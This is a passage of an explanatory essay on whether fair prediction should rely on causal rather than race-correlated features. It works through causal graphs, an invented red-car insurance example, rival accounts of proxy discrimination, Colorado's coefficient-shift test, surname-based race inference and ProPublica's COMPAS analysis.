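# Causal and correlational features in fair decision-making: the objection to race-correlated data

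## Causes, correlates and race in a prediction

Lenders, courts, hospitals, schools and employers often act on predictions about people, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, whether a defendant will commit another crime, or which patients will need the most care. Many of these predictions now come from statistical models, which find patterns in records of past cases that institutions then apply to new people. The target is what the decision-maker wants to know, and the features are the recorded facts that go into the model. The label is the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict, which may differ from the target. For example, a police department that wants to predict crime may have records only of arrests.

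A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, that law or morality largely forbids as a basis for decisions of this kind. Predictions can still correlate with race when the records omit it. Because of housing segregation in the United States, a borrower's ZIP code (postal district) correlates strongly with race. A lender's model that uses ZIP codes may therefore reject many of the same people as a model that uses race directly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains. A feature that stands in for a protected attribute is called a proxy, though philosophers disagree about exactly what makes a feature a proxy.

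Many philosophers and computer scientists use causation to distinguish fair from unfair uses of such data. On their view, a predictor should use causal features, which influence the target, so that changing the feature would change the target. It should avoid correlates, which help to predict the target without influencing it. Part of the view's appeal is that some correlates look absurd as grounds for a decision. Suppose that every borrower named Jamila in a bank's records happened to default. A model might give the next Jamila a lower score, although nobody could say what her name has to do with repaying a loan. The view also appeals to a moral intuition. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) start from the idea that it is unfair for people to fare differently because of things outside their control, such as where they were born or what race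 others take them to be, and conclude that designers should minimise the causal dependence of decisions on such things.

### Observing a variable and changing it

Suppose that people who drive red cars have more accidents than other people. An insurer that sees a red car can then reasonably predict a higher risk, but it would not expect repainting the car blue to make the owner a safer driver. The insurer can learn from observation what sort of person tends to choose red, but it would need an intervention (setting a variable from outside) to learn the effect of the color itself.

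Statisticians write P(accident | red) for the accident rate among the red cars actually on the road. They write P(accident | do(red)) for the rate that would follow if someone painted every car red and changed nothing else. Loftus and colleagues informally define one variable as a cause of another when at least two different interventions on the first would produce different distributions of the second.

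A small linear model of theirs, with the letters changed, shows how much the change in a target predicted from observing a feature can differ from the change caused by intervening on it. Let Z be a background variable. Let a feature X equal aZ plus random noise, and let a target Y equal bX + cZ plus separate random noise. If Z and both noises are independent and have a variance of one, then someone who observes X one unit higher should expect Y to be higher by b + ac/(a² + 1). Someone who raises X by one unit will raise Y by only b. With b = 0 and a = c = 1, observing X one unit higher raises the expected value of Y by half a unit, but raising X has no effect on Y.

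### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A causal graph is a diagram of such claims, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. The debate about race and prediction relies mainly on three small graphs.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables:

red car ← aggressive driving → accident

Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents, so colour and accidents correlate although neither influences the other. Among equally aggressive drivers the correlation disappears.

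A mediator lies on the way from a cause to its effect:

race → employment → default

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) uses a graph of this sort for lending. Some prejudiced employers refuse qualified applicants of one race, and employment affects whether a person defaults. In this scenario, race does influence default, through employers' decisions. If an analyst compares only people with the same employment, the correlation between race and default disappears here too.

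Correlations alone can't show whether the middle variable is a confounder or a mediator. In both graphs, the outer variables correlate until the analyst holds the middle one fixed. The graphs differ only in the direction of an arrow, which the analyst has to determine from knowledge of how driving or hiring works.

A collider is a common effect of two variables:

race → red car ← aggressive driving

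Here the outer variables start out unrelated, and holding the middle one fixed makes them correlate. If careful people in one racial group often buy red cars and careful people in the other rarely do, race becomes a clue to driving style among owners of red cars, even if both groups contain the same share of aggressive drivers. The same pattern can appear when a lender learns only from its past customers, because approval is a common effect of an applicant's finances and, where loan officers are biased, race.

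### The red car

Kusner and colleagues combined the confounder and the collider in one example, with the graph race → red car ← aggressive driving → accident. An insurer wants to predict accidents but can observe only the colour of the car, not aggressive driving. Members of one race are more likely to drive red cars, but they drive no more aggressively and have no more accidents than anyone else.

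In an invented example, two racial groups have 1,000 drivers each. In each group, 200 people drive aggressively and have a 30% risk of an accident, while the other 800 have a 5% risk, so the true average risk is 10% in both groups. In group A, 60% of the aggressive drivers and 40% of the others own red cars. In group B, 40% of the aggressive drivers and 10% of the others do.

Group A therefore has 440 red cars, 120 of them with aggressive drivers. Group B has 160, 80 of them with aggressive drivers. An insurer that knows only a car's colour pools the groups. It finds that a third of red-car owners are aggressive, which implies a risk of 13.3%, and that a seventh of the other owners are aggressive, which implies a risk of 8.6%.

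| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True average risk | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Predicted from colour alone: red car | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Predicted from colour alone: other car | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Predicted from colour alone: group average | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| Predicted from colour and race: red car | 11.8% | 17.5% |
| Predicted from colour and race: other car | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Predicted from colour and race: group average | 10.0% | 10.0% |

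Pricing on colour alone makes group A pay more than group B, although the two are equally safe. Adding race to the model closes the gap. Ignoring race, a policy the literature calls fairness through unawareness, can therefore create unfairness where there was none. This happens because car colour is a collider, affected by both race and aggression. A red car is weaker evidence of aggression in a group where many careful people like red than in a group where few do. An insurer that doesn't know a driver's race has to average across the groups.

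For a linear model, Kusner and colleagues proved the stronger result that including race in the regression makes the prediction counterfactually fair, which roughly means that it would have been the same had the person's race been different. Let colour be a continuous quantity X = αA + βU, where A is race and U is aggressiveness, and let accidents be Y = γU. A regression of Y on X alone fails this requirement because race shifts X. A regression on both X and A gives X a weight of γ/β and A a weight of −αγ/β. The race term cancels race's contribution to colour, leaving a prediction of γU, which depends only on the driver's aggressiveness.

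The correction is less complete with the yes-or-no colours in the table. The insurer cannot work out any one driver's aggressiveness from colour and race, so only the group averages become accurate. The predicted risk for the 80 careful drivers of red cars in group B rises from 13.3% to 17.5%, although their true risk is 5%.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) deals with the more familiar case in which the protected attribute does affect the price. If an analyst leaves race out of a regression, the remaining variables that correlate with race absorb its influence, which econometricians call omitted-variable bias. Draft rules from Colorado's insurance regulator in 2023 rest on the same idea. They call for comparing two versions of a model and treating a shift in a variable's coefficient as a sign that the variable may contribute to unfair discrimination. In the red-car case,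 race has no influence on accidents for other variables to absorb, yet leaving race out still does harm.

The insurer's two options correspond to two concepts in United States law. The UNC School of Government's *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration* (2025) describes disparate treatment as intentionally treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact arises when a seemingly neutral practice burdens a protected group more than others without "sufficient justification". The Supreme Court used that phrase in a housing case discussed in the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* Pricing on car colour alone resembles disparate impact. The repair, which charges two owners of red cars differently according to race, is disparate treatment on its face.

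It is now disputed how far disparate impact applies to credit. A federal rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued over the changes in October, as Rouzer reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

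### Two questions about a feature

Car colour and income both correlate with race, and people who object to race-correlated data tend to object to both without distinguishing them. The objections may be quite different. For any feature, we can ask whether it influences the target and how it came to correlate with race. Answering the first question does not settle the second.

| | Injustice produced the correlation with race | The correlation has another origin |
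|---|---|---|
| The feature influences the target | Income, in predicting whether a borrower will repay | A genetic variant that changes how the body processes a drug, in predicting whether the drug will work |
| The feature does not influence the target | ZIP code, in predicting whether a borrower will repay | Car colour, in predicting accidents, if the liking for red is a matter of taste |

ZIP code and car colour are usually seen as mere correlates, so a rule requiring causal features would exclude both. The rule would still let lenders use income, which is about as clear a cause of repayment as they could hope to find, because borrowers who earn more can more easily meet the payments. Yet the average Black American has a lower income and less wealth than the average white American. If past discrimination explains that gap, a bank that relies on income may wrong people by carrying an old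 injustice into a new domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this worry, called compounding injustice, to the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, among others. She treats it as a moral reason that other reasons can outweigh. Requiring causal features does not protect against this injustice when the feature is income.

In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) ask whether the feature would still help to predict the target in a similar world without the injustice, which is close to the second question but not identical to it. Their medical examples show the difference. Type 2 diabetes is more common in some marginalised communities, partly because of poor access to nutritious food and preventive care. But if diabetes makes a certain drug less effective, it would do so in a just society too, so diabetes passes their test. Low income and unstable housing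 also predict poor results from treatment, because patients struggle to attend appointments or store medicines. That link would vanish with equal access, so these features fail the test.

The table puts diabetes and low income in the same cell, as causes of the outcome that correlate with race through injustice. But while injustice has affected who has diabetes, it is the reason low income matters to the treatment at all. Loi and colleagues find it harder to defend withholding a scarce drug because of low income than because of diabetes. They point out that a hospital could remove the obstacle for low-income patients by providing transport or help with housing. Such help would not make the drug work better in a patient with diabetes.

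The bottom row of the table also groups different cases together. A feature may predict the target without influencing it because the two share a cause, as car colour and accidents do, or because they happen to coincide in the records, as with the borrowers named Jamila. The feature may also be an effect of the target, as a fever is an effect of an infection. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) calls this last kind of evidence "diagnostic" and uses "predictive" only for evidence that causes the outcome.

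### The argument in premises

Put as an argument, the objection to race-correlated data runs roughly as follows.

1. A decision about a person should rest on facts that bear on the target.
2. Race does not itself cause people to default on loans or to commit crimes.
3. A feature that correlates with race and does not influence the target borrows its predictive power from race or from past injustice.
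4. So it is objectionable to rely on such a feature.
5. Decision-makers should therefore use causal features instead.

In *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, Beigang (2020) defends the first two premises. He imagines a landlord who decides from an applicant's religion that the applicant will not pay the rent reliably, despite evidence of a secure job and good references from earlier landlords. The landlord gives group membership too much weight relative to what the applicant has chosen and done. Beigang proposes that a protected attribute may influence a prediction only as far as it influences the target. A severe visual impairment may therefore count against a driving licence applicant, because it affects the risk of an accident, but ethnicity may not count against a loan applicant, because in his view it has no effect on creditworthiness.

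His evidence for the second premise comes from crime. He notes that differences in crime rates between ethnic groups vanish once researchers control for certain socioeconomic factors, and he infers that ethnicity is not a cause of crime. The mediator graph shows why this doesn't follow. If race influenced crime only through poverty or unemployment, holding those fixed would also make the difference vanish. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that race has no influence apart from the circumstances of people of different races. The word "itself" in the second premise must therefore mean "apart from those circumstances". Kusner and colleagues, whose lending graph runs from race through employment to default, say plainly that race is a cause of default in such a world.

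The third premise has a counterpart in regulation. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) cites a US Federal Reserve definition of a proxy as a feature that predicts the target only through its association with a demographic group. The premise has moral appeal because a society that forbids lenders to use race, even where race would improve their predictions, has little reason to let them use a feature that predicts only because it tracks race. And if race does not itself cause default, such a feature presumably reflects how people of that race have been treated.

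The red car does not fit the third premise, because colour predicts risk only through its link to aggressive driving, not through race or injustice. The premise is better read as a generalisation about correlates like ZIP code than as a truth about every correlate. The complaint against pricing on colour needs a separate basis, namely that members of group A pay on average for a risk they do not pose.

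Each of the nine cases that follow bears on a particular step. Home addresses test premise 3, because the source of an address's predictive power is open to dispute. Criminal risk scores test premise 1, especially what it takes for a fact to bear on one individual. American litigation over neutral criteria that track race concerns the move from premise 3 to the verdict in step 4. Medicine tests premise 1 through scores of health need, where the label differs from the target, and premise 2 through equations for kidney function that have included race. Experiments with identical résumés under different names also concern premise 2 and what it could mean for race to cause anything. The law school and Berkeley cases concern whether the causal features that step 5 recommends remain acceptable when a protected attribute has influenced them. Census income records and a set of sixteen prediction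 tasks test whether step 5 is practical, which depends on whether anyone can identify the causal features in ordinary data and how well models that use them predict in new places.

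## Home address in lending and insurance

In the 1930s the United States government created new agencies to rescue the mortgage market. One, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, drew maps of more than 200 cities that graded each neighbourhood by the risk of lending there. It coloured the lowest grade red, and its surveyors treated the presence of Black residents as a reason for a low grade. Another, the Federal Housing Administration, insured private mortgages but largely refused to do so in Black neighbourhoods. Historians disagree about how much the maps changed what banks did, but the practice of denying credit by neighbourhood is called redlining after the red areas on them. Congress outlawed racial discrimination in mortgage lending in 1968 and in other credit during the 1970s.

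A lender can now produce a similar pattern without a map and without knowing anyone's race. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, imagines a bank whose algorithm learns from records without racial labels. The algorithm uses ZIP codes to predict repayment, and the bank disproportionately turns away Black and Latino applicants. Deleting ZIP codes would not solve the problem, because an algorithm trained on the remaining data would pick up other features that correlate with race, perhaps slightly less well.

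Much now depends on whether a ZIP code counts as a proxy for race. If the federal credit rule of July 2026 survives in court, borrowers cannot use the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to challenge a lender for disparate impact. They can still allege disparate treatment, which, as *Now You See Me Now You Don't* explains, generally covers decisions based on proxies for race as well as on race itself.

Whether an address is a causal feature depends on what is being predicted. A borrower who moves across a ZIP code boundary, keeping the same salary and debts, is about as likely to repay as before. There are exceptions, such as a homeowner who can't sell because local house prices have collapsed, but for most loans the ZIP code is only correlated with repayment. In car insurance, however, a driver who moves from a quiet town to a city with heavy traffic and frequent theft becomes more likely to make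 a claim. A rule that allows only causal features might therefore forbid a bank from using a ZIP code but allow an insurer to use it.

### What makes a feature a proxy

Hellman uses examples to compare rival accounts of proxies. Besides the bank's ZIP codes, she considers a life insurer in a place where the law forbids insurers to use genetic information. The insurer's algorithm has no genetic test results but records whether a customer belongs to a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. She also considers a hiring system that marks down graduates of Wellesley and Smith, two women's colleges.

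The simplest account treats any feature that correlates strongly with the protected attribute as a proxy for it. But correlation depends on the population. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, imagines a feature that has no correlation with the protected attribute in the world as a whole, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. A rare feature can also correlate weakly with the attribute even if everyone with the feature has the attribute. If half of 10,000 job applicants are women, and 50 of those women and none of the men attended a women's college, the correlation between attending such a college and being a woman is only 0.07.

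Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz proposed a narrower account in 2020, in which a feature is a proxy when it predicts the target only because it correlates with the protected attribute. An analyst can check this by holding the protected attribute fixed and seeing whether the feature still predicts the target. Membership of the support group qualifies because, among people who carry the gene, those who joined a Facebook group are presumably no more likely to fall ill than those who didn't. The women's colleges probably qualify too, if the system learned from the records of a firm that preferred men, since nothing suggests that the firm liked Wellesley graduates less than other women. ZIP codes do not qualify because, as Hellman points out, they also correlate with income and wealth, so they would still help to predict repayment among borrowers of the same race.

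Historical accounts give the opposite answers on the bank and the insurer. Hellman both proposed and criticised one in a 2023 article. On that account, a feature is a proxy when it correlates with the protected attribute and a history of discrimination explains the correlation. ZIP codes qualify because segregation explains their correlation with race, but membership in the support group does not, since people with a genetic disease would seek each other out even in a society that had never mistreated them.

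The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson defends a purer version, which Hellman discusses at length. Johnson's test is whether the feature picks out the people it does because of a chain of events that began with discrimination. The feature need not correlate with race now. Suppose a lender's software still marks down a district that surveyors coloured red in 1938, although rising rents have since replaced nearly all its Black residents with white ones. On Johnson's account, the district could still count as a proxy for race. That fits the thought that the lender is relying on a racist map, but a complaint of racial discrimination is odd when most of the people who now lose out are white.

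| | Strong correlation | Predicts only through the protected attribute | Discrimination explains whom it picks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP code, for race | Yes, in segregated cities | No | Yes |
| Support group, for a genetic condition | Yes | Yes | No |
| Women's college, for sex | All graduates are women, but few women are graduates | Probably | Probably, since men's colleges once shut women out |

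American constitutional law follows yet another view, on which a feature is a proxy only if the decision-maker chose it to select people by the protected attribute. None of the three examples would be a proxy on this view.

According to the third premise of the argument against race-correlated data, a correlate gets its predictive power "from race or from past injustice". Only the claim about injustice applies to the ZIP code, and even that claim needs qualifying, because the bank's algorithm also marks down white borrowers in poor white towns, where low incomes may have nothing to do with racial discrimination.

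### Treating a feature as if it were race

Hellman now thinks it is largely a mistake to argue about which account is correct. People use the word "proxy" for all these relations, and she sees no way to decide which of them is really a proxy. She suspects that readers who consult their intuitions about the support group are really asking whether an insurer that uses it should face the same rules as one that uses genetic tests. She sees the same thing in Johnson's method of treating the feeling that a case is "morally dubious" as evidence that it involves a proxy.

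She therefore asks when a feature should be treated as if it were the protected attribute. If ZIP code were a proxy in this sense, the bank would have to justify using it to the same high standard as using race directly. The bank might occasionally succeed, so classing ZIP code as a proxy would not by itself make its use wrong.

For Hellman, whether an algorithm can discriminate by proxy depends on what discrimination is. She imagines Jack, who sincerely believes that race should not affect his hiring but unconsciously sees Jamal's application as weaker than Jane's because Jamal is Black. Jack has discriminated if discrimination requires only that race caused the worse treatment, but not if it requires treating race as a reason. An algorithm has no reasons in this sense, so people who think discrimination requires them will find proxy discrimination in machine learning only where a person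 arranged it. Hellman holds the causal view, under which many features can be proxies for race. Income is one, since race affects income through discrimination in work and schooling, and income then affects the loan decision.

She asks why the law protects some traits and not others, and answers that treating people differently by race or sex tends to express contempt for them, while treating them differently by the first letter of their surname does not. On her account, a feature is a proxy for a protected trait if using it expresses much the same thing as using the trait itself. Employers who exclude Wellesley graduates express roughly what they would by excluding women, so the college is a proxy for sex. ZIP code is a less clear case, but she finds it plausible as a proxy for race. Her reason is that people associate lending by neighbourhood with redlining, so the argument depends on public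 memory of redlining rather than on the history itself.

Hellman's account handles income well, since turning someone down for earning too little doesn't usually carry a racial message, but it handles machine learning less well. Suppose a model combines 400 facts about shopping and phone use into a score that identifies Black applicants almost perfectly. Nobody associates that combination with anything, so it is hard to see what using it would express. Yet the score seems a clearer stand-in for race than a ZIP code does. And if the public forgot about redlining, ZIP codes would stop being proxies on Hellman's account, although the lender's decisions and their effects would be the same.

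*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, agrees that no formal property makes a feature a proxy. It notes that American courts have recognised location and ancestry as proxies for race, but not pending criminal charges or hairstyles strongly associated with race. It also questions whether race can be separated from its proxies. In 1920 an Oregon court ruled that Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian-born US Army veteran, was entitled to citizenship. When the government appealed, the higher courts considered his caste, ancestry, religion and birthplace to decide whether he was white. If officials have long used such facts to assign people to races, the article argues, a programmer can't simply remove race from the data and keep the other facts. This is a problem for any statistical test that treats race as just another variable.

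### Paying for an old injustice

Some philosophers think the history of a feature matters morally whether or not we call the feature a proxy. Hellman's idea of compounding injustice is one example. She has long discussed insurers that charge more to women whose partners have beaten them. The violence does raise these women's risk of injury and death, but the surcharge makes them pay for a wrong that someone else did to them.

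The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson distinguishes this objection from one about patterned inequality, which concerns future effects. When the same group has fallen behind in housing, wealth and schooling, each accurate prediction tends to push it further behind, and the resulting pattern damages equality of status and opportunity.

One objection can apply strongly in a case where the other barely applies. A Black engineer who arrived from Ghana last year might rent a flat in a formerly redlined district. American discrimination in the 1930s has done little to her, so refusing her a loan would compound little injustice, but it would add to the pattern of racial disadvantage. A man who lost his savings through a wrongful conviction may have a strong complaint about compounded injustice even if he belongs to no disadvantaged group.

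Neither objection depends on whether a feature is causal. If anything, patterned inequality is a stronger objection to using income than to using ZIP code, because income carries more weight in most lending decisions.

Defenders of the objections can accept this. Other reasons can outweigh Hellman's duty, and the reasons for using income are strong. A lender that ignored income would make loans that people couldn't repay, and some of those borrowers would lose their homes. The case for using ZIP code is usually weaker, because it adds less once the lender knows an applicant's income, debts and payment history. This seems right, but it makes the difference between the two features a matter of degree. The difference also depends on how much ZIP code adds, which will vary between lenders.

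A bank founded in 2015 may object that it drew no maps and should not have to pay to repair an injustice that a federal agency caused. Those who worry about compounding reply that the duty concerns what the bank does now with the effects of the wrong, whoever committed it. Someone who knowingly buys a stolen bicycle can't excuse himself by saying that he wasn't the thief. The comparison is imperfect because the bicycle belongs to its owner, while a borrower has no prior right to the bank's money.

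On the forward-looking view, the decision about who should pay doesn't depend on who was at fault. One bank that gives up a useful predictor may lose money to its rivals and barely change the pattern. This is a reason to prefer rules that bind every lender, or public loan guarantees, over relying on one firm's conscience.

### What a model does with an address

Tschantz's framework breaks claims about proxies into separate relations between the feature, the protected attribute and the model's prediction. Regulators need something they can check, and in the bank's case these relations become questions about its model.

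| Relation | Question about the bank's model |
|---|---|
| Capacity | How accurately can someone infer race from a ZIP code? |
| Use | If only the ZIP code on an application changes, does the score change? |
| Protected attribute unused | Is race absent from the model's inputs? |
| Impact | Do scores differ between racial groups? |
| Consequential use | Does the use of ZIP codes produce that difference? |
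| Use induced by capacity | Does the model use ZIP codes because they track race? |
| Substitution | Does the model use ZIP codes because it has no access to race? |

The question about use is causal, and an auditor can easily test it by submitting the same application twice with different ZIP codes. The last three questions are harder because they are about whether one relation explains another. For example, a model may use ZIP codes and produce a racial gap even though the gap comes entirely from income. Tschantz places Prince and Schwarcz's account under use induced by capacity. This differs from substitution, since some algorithms spread weight over every correlated feature and would still use ZIP codes even if they also had data on race. He concludes that "proxy discrimination" has no single definition and refers to a cluster of related concerns.

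*Now You See Me Now You Don't*, written by an employee of the online lender Upstart, deals only with capacity. Lenders often measure capacity by average correlation, so they could miss the women's colleges. The paper instead looks for the single value or range of a feature that reveals the most about group membership. In one simulation, a feature had a correlation of only 0.02 with the group, but 91% of the people in its most revealing range were members.

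The paper also adjusts the cut-off for group size, because a fixed cut-off would almost never detect a proxy for a small minority. If a lender flags any value for which at least 95% of holders belong to one group, members of a group that makes up half the population must be at least 19 times as likely as others to have that value. Members of a group that makes up 3% must be at least about 614 times as likely. The paper keeps this ratio, the strength of evidence, at 19 for every group, which lowers the cut-off for the 3% group to 37%.

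The paper proposes altering a flagged feature's values until they reveal less, instead of deleting the feature. In California census records, deleting a schooling variable made income predictions slightly worse. Altering the variable preserved between half and nine-tenths of its contribution, depending on the strength of the alteration.

The weak point is deciding how strong the evidence must be. The paper suggests that lenders could set the standard by comparison with features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, which differ clearly between racial groups. But a standard based on those features can't show whether reviewers should have accepted them.

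### The coefficient-shift test

The test that Colorado's insurance regulator drafted in 2023 comes closer to Prince and Schwarcz's account. An analyst first fits a regression of some outcome, such as the price charged or the cost of claims, on the suspect feature and the accepted risk factors:

outcome = μ + φ × feature + accepted factors + error

The analyst then fits it again with race included:

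outcome = μ′ + φ′ × feature + κ × race + accepted factors + error

The proxy effect is φ − φ′. In the simplest case it equals κ × δ, where δ is how much the share of one racial group differs between people with the feature and people without it.

Suppose that an insurer covers 1,000 drivers in a northern district and 1,000 in a southern one, with these average yearly costs:

| | White drivers | Black drivers | All drivers |
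|---|---|---|---|
| North | 300 drivers, $460 each | 700 drivers, $510 each | $495 |
| South | 800 drivers, $400 each | 200 drivers, $450 each | $410 |

Living in the north appears to add $85 when the regression omits race, but adds $60, the difference between northern and southern drivers of the same race, when race is included. The coefficient therefore falls by $25, or 29%. This equals the $50 difference between Black and white drivers in the same district multiplied by 0.5, the difference between the Black share of drivers in the north (70%) and in the south (20%).

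Suppose instead that every driver in the north costs $495 and every driver in the south costs $410, whatever their race. Adding race now produces no shift. But an insurer that prices by district charges the same premiums in both cases, an average of $476 for Black drivers and $433 for white drivers. Under the test, the district is a partial proxy in the first case and not a proxy in the second. If segregation explains why Black drivers live in the costlier district, pricing by district is objectionable in both cases by the historical account, but the test finds no problem in the second.

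The result also depends on the choice of outcome, which in the example is the cost of claims. If the auditor used prices instead, and the insurer set them by district alone, race would add nothing to the regression and the shift would be zero in both cases. A shift would appear only if something other than district affected prices and also correlated with race.

A change in a feature's coefficient when race is added to the regression does not always show that the feature is a proxy for race. In the linear version of the red-car example, the coefficient on colour rises because colour is better evidence of aggressive driving once the analyst accounts for racial differences in taste. In the insurance example, the coefficient falls. Colorado's draft would have treated a shift in either direction as a warning sign.

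### Credit scores and car insurance

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, had already used this approach in a study that Congress ordered. FTC (2007) examined the scores that insurers calculate from customers' credit records. The data came from five companies with 27% of the car insurance market, according to the trade news site insideARM. Customers with the lowest scores were twice as likely to make a claim as those with the highest.

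The FTC found that scores differed between racial and ethnic groups, and that the differences probably affected what those groups paid. But it attributed very little of this to the scores acting as a proxy for race and ethnicity, which it estimated raised the predicted risk of African Americans by 1.1% and of Hispanics by 0.7%. It concluded that a relatively small part of the scores' predictive power came from their correlation with race. It also tried and failed to build an alternative score that would narrow the differences between groups and still predict risk well.

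One of the five commissioners, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented because she distrusted the data. Consumer groups complained instead that the study did not explain why people with poor credit make more claims. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) warned that unless such an explanation was required, insurers could price by hair colour. This is a demand for causal features, and the FTC's figures don't meet it. They show that credit scores predict claims among people of the same race. A score could do that without influencing anyone's driving, and the gap in premiums could still result from past injustice.

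*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, a more recent application, found larger shifts. It used quotes that ProPublica journalists had collected from 34 Illinois insurers for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents. Only her ZIP code varied. In areas where most residents were not white, the average quote was 35.5% higher than elsewhere, but claims costs were only 11.6% higher, according to state figures. After the researchers adjusted for claims costs and for being in Chicago, every insurer still charged $34 to $158 more a year in those areas.

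The paper's main contribution is a correction to the margin of error used when comparing two regressions. Analysts usually treat the regressions as if they came from separate data and add up their uncertainties. But both use the same prices, so their errors largely cancel when one coefficient is subtracted from the other. Similarly, someone who weighs a suitcase before and after removing a book can trust the difference even if the scale reads a little too high both times. The correction made the margin of error 92% smaller on average. With it, all 34 insurers showed a statistically significant shift, whereas none did under the usual formula. For 16 insurers, the shift was also larger than 10%, a threshold the researchers chose themselves.

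The feature they tested, however, was the state's own measure of claims costs, which was the only rating variable in the public data and is close to what insurers are supposed to price on. A shift in its coefficient shows that it overlaps with an area's racial make-up, but it would be strange to conclude from this that insurers should ignore it. The stronger finding is the extra $34 to $158, which remained after adjusting for claims costs. Even that could partly reflect risks missing from the data, as the insurance industry argued when ProPublica first published its analysis. The cost figures were several years older than the quotes and did not describe each company's own customers.

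### Inferring race from names and addresses

Both versions of the test require the analyst to know each customer's race, but American lenders generally may not ask for it except on mortgage applications. Regulators and companies therefore estimate it from surnames and addresses. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, multiplies the share of each racial group among people with a given surname by the share of that group's population who live in a given area, and then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that half the people with some surname are Black and half are white, and that one in 10,000 Black Americans and one in 50,000 white Americans live in a certain area. The method gives a person with that surname in that area a five in six probability of being Black. A newer version also uses first names.

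The method assumes that names and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false wherever relatives live near each other. Federal agencies still relied on it in a series of car-loan cases that began in 2013, when they ordered Ally Bank to pay $80 million to customers. Critics in Congress called the method junk science.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, compared the newer version's labels with the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. Of the voters it labelled Black, 73.9% were Black and more than a fifth were white. It labelled almost a third of Black voters white.

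To see how this affects an audit, the researchers gave each voter the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and sex. Based on the race voters reported, the average premium was $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. The researchers calculated that mislabelling alone should shrink this gap to $1.71. Many voters labelled Black are white, which lowers that group's average, and about one in nine voters labelled white is Black, which raises the average for that group.

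But when they ran the regression with the inferred labels, the gap grew to $3.42. The labels depend partly on where people live, so Black voters in mostly white areas are especially likely to be mislabelled as white, and white voters in mostly Black areas as Black. The group labelled Black is therefore more concentrated than the real Black population in Black neighbourhoods, where premiums tend to be higher. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the inferred labels somewhat understated the true gap. Xin and colleagues conclude that audits of this kind can hide or exaggerate real disparities and should be used only as a diagnostic tool.

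The problem is especially awkward when the suspect feature is an address. An analyst testing whether ZIP code stands in for race has used the address to estimate each customer's race, so some of the correlation between ZIP code and estimated race comes from the estimation method.

### Colorado's unfinished rules

Colorado has gone further than most states in trying to require these tests by law. A 2021 statute forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race or other protected attributes. A 2023 draft regulation would have required life insurers to infer applicants' race from their names and addresses and check for racial differences in approval rates and premiums. A statistically significant difference of more than five percentage points in approval rates, or 5% in average premiums, would have triggered the coefficient-shift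 test on individual features.

The life insurance industry objected that the draft was too rigid, and in 2024 its trade association proposed a version that would also adjust for the model's own output. This adjustment would limit the analysis to differences that arise after the model scores applicants. If a model gives Black applicants worse scores because of where they live, an analyst who compares only applicants with the same score will not see that disparity.

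Colorado finalised amendments in August 2025 that extended its rules on managing such data, previously limited to life insurers, to car and health insurers, with full compliance due by 1 July 2026, according to the Actuarial Review. The rules cover credit scores, shopping patterns and data from devices that track driving. The state had not yet adopted a standard for quantitative testing when it issued the bulletin summarised in ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, and insurers need not describe any such testing in their annual reports until it does.

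## Criminal risk scores and evidence about an individual

Many American courts use risk scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and some also use them in sentencing and parole. The best-known score is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which a company then called Northpointe sold to courts across the country. It draws on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff answer from criminal records. Race is not one of the questions. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe disclosed that its formula includes education and whether the defendant has a job, but kept the calculation secret.

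COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of about 7,200 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. It counted a new arrest as reoffending, although arrests are a flawed measure of crime, and treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

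| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Had a medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but had a medium or high score. The false negative rate is the share of people who did reoffend but had a low score. Classification parity requires both rates to be equal across groups, and COMPAS was far from meeting it. ProPublica also calculated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex whose records were similar both before and after they were scored.

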